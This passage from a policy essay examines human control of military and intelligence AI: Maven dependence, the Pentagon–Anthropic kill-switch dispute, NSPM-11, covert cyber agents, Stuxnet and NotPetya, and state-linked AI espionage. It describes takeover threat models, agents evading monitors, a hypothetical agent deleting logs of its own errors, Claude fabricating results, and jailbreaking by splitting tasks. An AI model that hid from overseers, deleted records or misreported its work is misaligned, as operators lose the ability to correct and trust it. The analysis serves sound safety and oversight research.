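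An agent could seek broader permissions innocently, because they do speed up deliveries. A self-directed agent seeking access for other purposes could do the same. Approval is meant as a form of option control, but it works poorly if the agent drafts its own options and nobody reads them closely.

### Dependence without resistance

Takeover scenarios include shutdown resistance on the assumption that people will try to stop an AI that is gaining power. A system that people depend on and no longer check does not need to resist. Its operators could have a working off switch and never use it, because people may not notice a problem, and if they do, switching the system off may look worse than leaving it on.

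The idea that military demand selects against dangerous agents has a serious gap. A buyer can test whether an agent obeys a shutdown command, but even an agent with no tendency to resist might pursue a faulty objective for years if nobody gives the command. Buyers also reward reliability, and people are most likely to stop checking software that is reliable.

Maven has some of the conditions for this kind of dependence. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Each replacement leaves commanders with one fewer system to fall back on if they have to switch Maven off.

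But Maven does not appear to have goals of its own, and dependence on such software is more likely to lead to mistakes than to a takeover. This dependence resembles the passive loss of control described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It becomes more dangerous if the software is an agent that can plan, has wide permissions and pursues a goal its users did not intend.

The Pentagon has also shown that it can remove AI it uses heavily. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials in September expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. This is good evidence that the Pentagon does not depend on a particular model, but weaker evidence that it could do without AI, because it was switching to other companies' models. It also acted because of a dispute with the supplier, which it could not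 overlook, whereas a subtle fault in the models' work might not have prompted anyone to act.

### Can better procedures restore control?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from bad management, which armed forces can correct by training officers to question software, logging what it recommended and why, and slowing down decisions that do not need to be fast.

The West Point experiment offers some support for training. The Air Force's 2003 permission rule for Patriot shows that slower procedures can also return the decision to fire to people, though that rule greatly reduced readiness. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares old records with new images could catch the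 kind of error that put the school on the list. But officers may check even less carefully themselves if they assume a second program has already done so. No public figures show whether the changes have reduced mistakes.

Logs like those the Senate's draft would require mostly help after the event, and only if someone has the time and authority to act on them. Investigators sent their findings on Minab to Central Command in April, and an official told KEYT that the failures went back years. In February, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

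Armed forces could test whether approval works by inserting known errors into practice recommendations and counting how many each reviewer catches. They could also ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the software's answer. Exercises in which a command works without Maven for several days would maintain older skills and show how much a real shutdown would disrupt operations.

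## Who may switch a military AI system off, its maker or its user?

An off switch gives control over an AI system, and the system's maker may want one as much as the army that runs it does. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fought over how much control a maker should keep. The Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic turned out to be unable to do either to a model already in service, though it does decide how each new version behaves.

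The White House has since told agencies to ensure that no company can disable AI that troops depend on. The US government therefore wants to be the only one able to switch such systems off. That demand is still a reason against AI that disobeys its users, but it leaves nobody outside the government able to stop a system when its users should but don't.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.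 Anthropic thought that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

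On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

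The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The 2010 law concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person" and also covers someone who would "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go to a particular appeals court, so Anthropic had to contest the designations in two courts at once.

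### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports linked the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

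Anthropic testified that it hands over a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot then "access, alter, or shut down" it. The company cannot read what military users type. Software in the military version scores prompts for risk but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it for operations. The two excluded uses were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

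The government submitted nothing to rebut this. According to Lin's order, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, and that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company not to do so.

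Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond first, and misused the 2010 law. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

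### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews designations under the 2018 law, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, had already dismissed the off-switch argument at the May hearing. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he told Anthropic's side to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

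In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic controls Claude through training. Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, described in Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Katsas also thought the disagreement over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

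Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. But the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how those behave. According to the opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it accepted that the company's intentions might be noble.

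That reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, she thought Congress meant it to cover deception and subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when what Congress said about the law supported a different reading.

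The two rulings are compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, which defines risk more narrowly. But the label remains, because Anthropic needed to win both cases to have the Pentagon remove it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, was among the request's supporters, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's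 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What NSPM-11 demands of companies

While the courts were considering one company's case, Trump extended the Pentagon's concern to every supplier. His June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI systems that troops depend on for their missions. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interpreted this to mean that a company cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own.

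The text leaves some doubt about whether a company may disable a system with permission, because the words about approval come directly after "modify". The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies those words to disabling and degrading as well. On that reading, a company and an agency could agree in advance on how the company would shut down a faulty system.

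The rule restricts what a company is able to do, so a promise not to use a remote switch might not be enough. However, agencies may enforce it "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause can forbid a company to use a switch but leave the switch in place. The version of Claude that Anthropic described in court would already satisfy most of the rule, because Anthropic could not access it. Trained refusals are a harder case, because an agency could argue that a developer who trains a model to refuse certain tasks has kept a way to "prevent use" of it, much as the appeals court reasoned about the 2018 law.

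NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. A single refusal to sign a contract would probably not count as such a pattern. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for companies they still need, but must report each one to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days.

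The same policies call for reliable, controllable AI, so in principle agencies could also drop a company that kept selling them agents they could not control. But the memorandum is much less specific about AI that escapes control than about companies that keep control of it. It addresses the requirements for reliable, controllable AI to agencies, and does not explain when a company's products would count as misconduct.

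### Removing the maker's switch without making AI harder to stop

The Pentagon can keep a maker from accessing a military AI system without buying AI that resists shutdown. The simplest method is to run the Pentagon's copy of the model on a closed network where the company has no account. This does not depend on the model's dispositions, and an operator can still switch the model off in the usual way.

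Training an agent to refuse its maker's commands would be riskier. The agent might then reject genuine commands, as the hypothetical underwater drone that ignores fake recall orders might. NSPM-11 does not require such training, and isolation makes it unnecessary as long as the agent stays on a government-controlled network.

The Pentagon's fear of a secretly altered model also partly resembles the fear behind takeover scenarios. Officials worried that training might have given Claude tendencies they had not asked for and could not detect. It makes little difference to the user whether the maker chose such a tendency deliberately or it arose by accident in training. If the Pentagon developed good tests for hidden changes by a supplier, those tests might also reveal an agent with aims of its own.

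But the Pentagon mostly treated the problem as a question of whether it could trust Anthropic, and replaced it with another supplier. This protects the Pentagon from Anthropic's policies but does little about accidents in model training, which can happen at any company. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than its competitors.

### The case for leaving control with the user

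Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to pay for a war, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. If a company disapproved of a war and disabled the software that coordinates air defence, people might die because of a decision that no public official had made. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology is an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the appeals court.

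Even a contractual veto could cause trouble. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer facing a missile attack could not wait for a company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. But a force with a dozen AI suppliers could face a dozen sets of company rules, and commanders would have to remember which applied to which system.

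Another argument for removing the maker's access concerns security, and it bears more directly on takeover. If a company could disable or alter the AI in an entire army, anyone who broke into the company could do the same, and so could a self-directed agent that had gained control of the company's systems.

The argument from democratic authority clearly supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which Anthropic and Lin both accepted. It less clearly supports a label that also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the military. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures. The appeals court's majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into every use of Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the majority's view that the president and the defense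 secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

### The case for an outside check

The person who misuses a weapon is often the one who can switch it off. Torges fears that a commander could attempt a coup with an obedient robot force. If that happened, a supplier that refused to take part would be an obstacle to the coup from outside the chain of command.

"All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government makes the first judgment about what is lawful and may keep that judgment secret. The law can also be out of date. Amodei argued for the surveillance exclusion on the grounds that laws written before modern AI allow things few people would have thought possible. The maker may also know better than the user where a model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits reflected its knowledge of how its models behave, not an attempt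 to second-guess military operations.

In practice, Anthropic offered a modest check. The company could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have struggled to notice a violation. Neither exclusion would have prevented an attack like the one on the school in Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision. A company also has commercial interests, and its leaders may be wrong about a war or change their minds under pressure. Courts, legislators and inspectors would be better placed to check the government, since they have public authority and can demand secret records. Anthropic's limits mattered because those institutions had not yet set comparable ones.

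### When the maker finds a flaw after deployment

The strongest reason to give the maker some role is that developers keep studying their models after release and may discover a danger that neither they nor the buyer found in testing.

Suppose a company supplies the Navy with an agent that manages repairs and spare parts. Four months later, the company's researchers find that on long tasks the agent sometimes deletes log entries that record its own mistakes. The company can withdraw the model that afternoon from customers who use it on the company's servers. The Navy's copy runs on a closed network, so the company has to persuade officials to act.

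If the officials agree, they can switch the agent off immediately, but they may hesitate if ships in a war zone depend on it. A proper repair would take longer because the company would have to train a new model and the Pentagon would have to test it. Until then, the Navy would have to rely on the flawed agent, an older one, a competitor's product or human clerks.

The company also cannot see the Navy's prompts or results, so it cannot tell whether the flaw has already caused harm. The Navy could search its logs, but the agent may have deleted the relevant entries. Together, the company's researchers and the Navy's staff might work out what had happened, but only if they were willing to share secrets.

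Most of this would have been true of Claude before NSPM-11, because Anthropic already had no access to the deployed model. The memorandum turns that arrangement into a general rule, so a future supplier could not keep an emergency switch without the government's consent. The government loses a second party that could stop a dangerous system quickly while officials were still debating what to do, but it avoids the risk that this party shuts the system down by mistake or during a battle.

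Distrust makes the loss more serious. While phasing Claude out, the Pentagon was running models from a company that Michael's memorandum had called hostile. If Anthropic had reported a dangerous flaw during those months, some officials might have suspected a negotiating tactic. Suppliers may also have become more cautious. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, good intentions are no defence, so a company that insisted on withdrawing a model over the Pentagon's objections could risk a designation of its own. A company that feared this might report a flaw late or play it down, but one that stayed silent before a disaster would probably suffer more.

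A duty to warn could recover some of what the government gives up. A contract might require the supplier to report any dangerous flaw within a day, and require a named official outside the unit using the system to decide within two days whether to suspend it. Only the government could switch the system off, but its officials would find a warning harder to ignore. NSPM-11's public text contains no such duty. It defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and fixing malfunctions, but none of its published orders uses the term. It also calls for a classified annex and further guidance, which may include a duty to warn.

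## Do intelligence and cyber agencies want the same control?

Agencies that spy on or sabotage foreign computer networks have good reasons to want software they can stop. A tool that escapes can reveal who made it, damage computers its owner never meant to touch, and end up in other hands. But AI that can hide, survive attempts to remove it, and act without instructions is also useful for covert work. Covert work is therefore the hardest case for the argument that government buyers will discourage dangerous agents.

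In the state-linked AI campaigns that have become public, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The agents helped their operators hide from defenders, and there is no public sign that they hid anything from the operators. But because these campaigns are run in secret, very few people could find out if an agent did.

### What covert work asks of an agent

Suppose an agency wants to read a foreign ministry's email for two years. Every message between its software and headquarters gives the ministry's security staff a chance to notice the intrusion, so the agency wants to send few. It also wants the software to survive routine clean-ups and leave little for investigators to find. Conventional spying programs already do some of this by following fixed rules. An AI agent could go further by working out for itself what to do when the ministry replaced a server.

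An agent trying to gain power against its owners' will would need similar abilities. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not require senior officials to review such an agent.

Software also lacks the physical limits that make an uncontrolled drone tolerable. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a rogue physical weapon soon runs short of fuel, ammunition or maintenance, and compare losing control of one to an industrial accident. A software agent that can copy itself needs none of these, though it needs computers to run on.

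Dubber and Lazar also worry about a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate by itself if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. They expect it to appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. A cautious designer would normally make a weapon stop when it loses contact with its owner, but a dead hand would treat lost contact as a possible reason to attack, so its owner could not shut it down by disconnecting it. When Dubber and Lazar wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber weapon.

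Most cyber work is less demanding. An agency that uses AI to find flaws in software, sort stolen documents or test its own defences can keep the AI on its own computers and watch it continuously. The most capable models also need too much computing power to run unnoticed on an ordinary office server. In the campaigns Anthropic has described, Claude ran on servers outside the victims' networks and sent commands into them. Closing its account stops an agent that works this way, although the tools it has planted may remain.

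The demand that matters most for takeover scenarios is therefore the narrower one for agents that can run inside an enemy's network with little or no outside contact. Just Security argues that states have powerful incentives to pursue highly autonomous cyber agents. Smaller and more efficient models would make it easier to build an agent that needs no outside server.

### Why an agency would want limits

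An escaped copy gives investigators code to study. They may trace it to its maker through similarities with earlier tools, and once they know what to look for, they can remove it from networks where it was still working. An agent that took over extra computers for its own purposes would be more likely to be discovered. A spy agency therefore has reason to want an agent that takes as little as possible, which counts against the power-seeking described in takeover scenarios.

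Bystanders are also at risk because governments, hospitals and companies everywhere use much of the same software. A program that can damage an enemy's computers can often damage an ally's, or those of the country that made it.

Other people may also reuse the tool. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Within three months, two destructive programs had used one of them. The first, WannaCry, disrupted British hospitals, and the US government blames North Korea for it. A security researcher halted most of its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran, in effect an off switch that anyone who found it first could have used.

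Recalling software is close to impossible once copies exist. ARTEX is an openly available AI system for testing network security, and hackers began using it for real attacks in the summer of 2026. Its developer withdrew it in October. According to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces an FBI alert, modified and archived copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible online between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Still, if a state lost control of a similar agent, an order to stop using it would probably have little effect.

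### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two older programs, neither of which used AI, show how differently states can treat these risks.

A security company in Belarus discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. It targeted the equipment controlling uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged responsibility. Its makers had clearly tried to restrain it. It interfered with machinery only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, it could spread from an infected USB drive to no more than three computers, and it was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

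Stuxnet still spread far beyond Natanz. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials blamed a faulty new version for the escape. The targeting check worked much better than the limits on spreading, and most infected computers suffered no serious harm. But Stuxnet's discovery exposed the operation and let others study a sophisticated weapon.

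Stuxnet suggests that a state can care a great deal about limiting a tool and only partly succeed. Its makers could not simply recall it, because the control network at Natanz was not connected to the internet, so they had to rely on limits written in advance. One of these limits, an expiry date, was sensible for a program that could not edit its own code. An AI agent that can rewrite its tools might drop the date from a new version, by mistake or because the date interfered with its task, so the agency would need to put the timer where the agent could not change it.

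NotPetya was the second program to use the leaked NSA tool. It began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others, and a White House estimate put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military, but Russia denied responsibility.

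NotPetya did not check for a particular target, as Stuxnet had, and damaged almost any vulnerable Windows computer it reached. Some of the victims were Russian, including the state oil company Rosneft, so its makers probably did not intend all of the harm. They may have misjudged how far it would spread through international companies' internal networks. But Stuxnet had shown seven years earlier that a program could check where it was before doing damage, so whoever released NotPetya either thought such a check was not worth the effort or did not mind leaving it out.

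The two cases differ more in the desire for control than in the ability to achieve it. The consequences of carelessness may explain part of the difference. Commanders restricted the Patriot missile system in 2003 after it killed people on their own side, but most of NotPetya's damage fell on foreigners. The United States responded with sanctions and, in 2020, charges against six Russian military intelligence officers, but a government willing to accept such responses has less reason to build careful limits into its next tool.

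### What people still decided in AI-run campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

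Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People selected the targets and made the decisions most likely to expose the operation or escalate it. They approved moving from looking for weaknesses to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in, and Claude then worked for another one to four hours.

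This is a form of human approval, but a limited one, because people only briefly review a long stretch of work. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. This practical reason for keeping people involved will weaken as agents become more reliable, but the political reasons for choosing targets carefully will remain.

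The group also had to deceive Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. The campaign is evidence of misuse, not of a self-directed agent, because Claude did not choose to spy on anyone.

A later case automated more of the concealment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, including an espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. The operators had AI agents monitor whether security products had detected their tools. When a tool was detected, the agents altered it and tried again until it went undetected. A person stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

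Here, a state-linked buyer asked for persistence against an opponent trying to remove its tools. But the persistence was a feature of the whole operation, and the agents were not protecting themselves from being switched off. Across the hacking cases in the report, Anthropic found that people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic can see only how its own models are used, so it could have missed a more autonomous campaign that used a different model.

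Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases, which shows the risk a spy agency takes when it uses a foreign company's AI. The company can monitor the agency's work, cut off its access and publish what it finds. An agency can avoid this by running a model on its own servers, but then the AI company could no longer expose the work, as Anthropic did with these two campaigns.

States are no longer the only ones able to run such operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the same Anthropic report, which includes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days" (flaws unknown to a program's maker) in a month. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against governments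 and law enforcement since October, but did not identify who was behind them. Intelligence agencies can be strict about the agents they buy, but they have little influence over agents that students and criminals assemble from public tools.

### Claude Mythos at the National Security Agency

The United States is also using advanced AI for this work, though few details are public. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA had access to Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut the company off. It was unclear how the NSA used the model. Other organisations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

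In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, a Tom's Hardware article on the story, adds that the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers helped with active operations. "Offensive" could describe a model that finds a flaw for human hackers to exploit, or an agent that breaks into a network and decides what to do there. Only the second use would reveal much about the agency's demand for autonomous agents.

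The NSA soon lost some of its access because the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic that month, forcing the company to pull back its newest models. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), some of the agency's analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, although earlier versions may have remained available. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare. NSPM-11, which the president had signed a week before the controls, is meant to stop companies from disabling AI that troops depend on, but it does not stop another part of the government from cutting off the supply.

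The NSA's interest shows that a secretive buyer will use a powerful general-purpose model when it can. It does not show what monitoring or shutdown arrangements the agency insisted on.

### Who can audit a secret operation?

A detailed log on an enemy's computer is evidence against the agency that put it there. If the agent runs on the agency's own servers, staff can record every command without leaving the log where the enemy might find it. If it runs alone inside the enemy's network, it has to store its records there, risk sending them back to the agency, or keep none. An agent that can send only a short summary also has to choose what to leave out.

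Who writes the log also matters. In the 2025 campaign, Claude wrote the notes that operators used to resume work and pass it to colleagues, but it invented some of its results. An auditor would want a second record, made by equipment the agent could not alter.

Few people would read even a complete log. They might include the team that ran the operation, the agency's lawyers, its inspector general and, if they asked, members of the congressional intelligence committees. US law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. The president must approve it in a written finding, and the government must report it to the committees, along with any significant failures. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the initial notice to eight congressional leaders.

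These rules make somebody answerable for an operation, but they do not specify what an AI agent must record. They also exclude much cyber work. Spying to collect information is generally not covert action, although the committees oversee it under other rules. Clandestine military operations in cyberspace are also exempt, because the law has treated them as traditional military activity since 2018. The Pentagon must instead notify the defence committees of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Such a notice could describe an operation without mentioning that the agent had strayed from its instructions.

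Using contractors may make failures harder to investigate. Just Security reports that a US memorandum on private companies conducting cyber operations for the government does not rule out AI agents, including ones that run for long periods. If a contractor's agent failed, investigators might have to collect records from the company as well as a government agency, and the company would have a commercial reason to play down the failure.

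NSPM-11 required a classified annex by 3 September 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the annex imposes strict rules on covert agents or exempts them from requirements that apply elsewhere. The White House's public text requires all national security AI to be controllable. Its accountability passage makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' rights, but does not mention an agent that exceeds its orders in a foreign network. There is a fair case for keeping some rules on covert agents secret, since an enemy who knew when an agent would shut itself down could try to trigger the shutdown.

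A dispute in June showed how hard it is to establish even basic facts. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One reported that an unnamed official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Both accounts could describe the same test. Warner is one of the few people whose job is to find out how serious it was, and the public has no way to judge for itself.

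Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failures. After the strike on the school in Minab, journalists could compare satellite images with the Pentagon's account. If an AI agent in a foreign network ignored its limits, the victim might never notice, and the agency that deployed it would have strong reason to keep quiet. Other agencies could then buy the same kind of agent without hearing of the problem.

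### Could learning to hide from an enemy teach an agent to hide from its operator?

An undercover police officer can lie to a gang for months and still file accurate reports. A covert AI agent would likewise need to hide from the enemy while being honest with the people it works for. Hiding from the enemy takes many of the same skills as hiding from its operators, so the agency would be relying on the agent's disposition not to use those skills on its operators.

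Training could blur the distinction between hiding from an enemy and hiding from the agency itself. To prepare an agent, an agency would probably build a practice network and reward the agent for completing its task unnoticed. But the agency's own staff would be running the monitoring software on that network. The agent might learn to avoid the enemy's monitors or monitors in general, and it would earn the same reward either way. A similar ambiguity in training led the coin-collecting agent to keep going to the coin's old spot.

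In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from OpenAI, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

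The second result suggests that it matters whether a model learns to deceive its user or to do something risky that its user has openly requested. An agency could therefore make clear throughout training that the operator had ordered the concealment, check the agent's reports to that operator against a full record of the practice network, and penalise every omission. But the experiment involved brief additional training and mostly short answers, so it cannot show whether the distinction would hold for an agent that spent months evading detection and rarely heard from its operator.

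Intelligence agencies also have an unusually strong reason to want honest AI agents, because they exist to provide accurate information. They have long experience of informants who invent stories or secretly work for the other side, and an AI agent that fabricated documents would soon lose its value. The pressure for honesty is strongest on facts the agency can check against other sources. An AI agent that supplied excellent intelligence but misreported its own activities would be harder to catch, and its operators would have less incentive to look.

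## Do other states insist on control, and does rivalry weaken it?

Countries other than the United States also buy AI for military use on a large scale. If China or Russia gained an advantage by accepting less human control, American commanders would come under pressure to accept less too. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the US might have to reconsider its own limits.

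China and Russia both publicly endorse human control of military AI, but China's definition of a forbidden weapon would rule out almost nothing that an army wants, and Russia has obstructed binding rules. Rivalry gives states a strong reason to let cheap, short-lived weapons strike without a human approving each attack. It gives them much less reason to build AI that they cannot stop, because such AI also endangers the state that owns it.

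### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that its members ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. An unacceptable weapon would have five characteristics:

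1. It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes in its task or controls it at any point.
3. Once it has started, nobody can terminate its operation.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The third and fifth characteristics resemble the agents in takeover scenarios more closely than anything in Directive 3000.09 does. Under the proposal, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them "at any time". Read literally, that is stricter than the American directive, which apparently permits a weapon that nobody can stop in mid-attack.

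Critics object that the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. It would not apply to a lethal, unsupervised drone that nobody can recall if the drone attacks only tanks and does not learn. The drone would not count as acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. China's paper does not explain what should happen to weapons that fall between the two categories, and it leaves each country to choose its own measures for the weapons it regulates.

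The fourth characteristic, that the weapon kills regardless of target, narrows the ban the most. China would give up very little by renouncing such weapons, because they would be as dangerous to the army that launched them as to the enemy, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako argues that the definition excludes many autonomous capabilities that China is developing. He thinks that in practice it fits a human on the loop better than a human who approves every strike.

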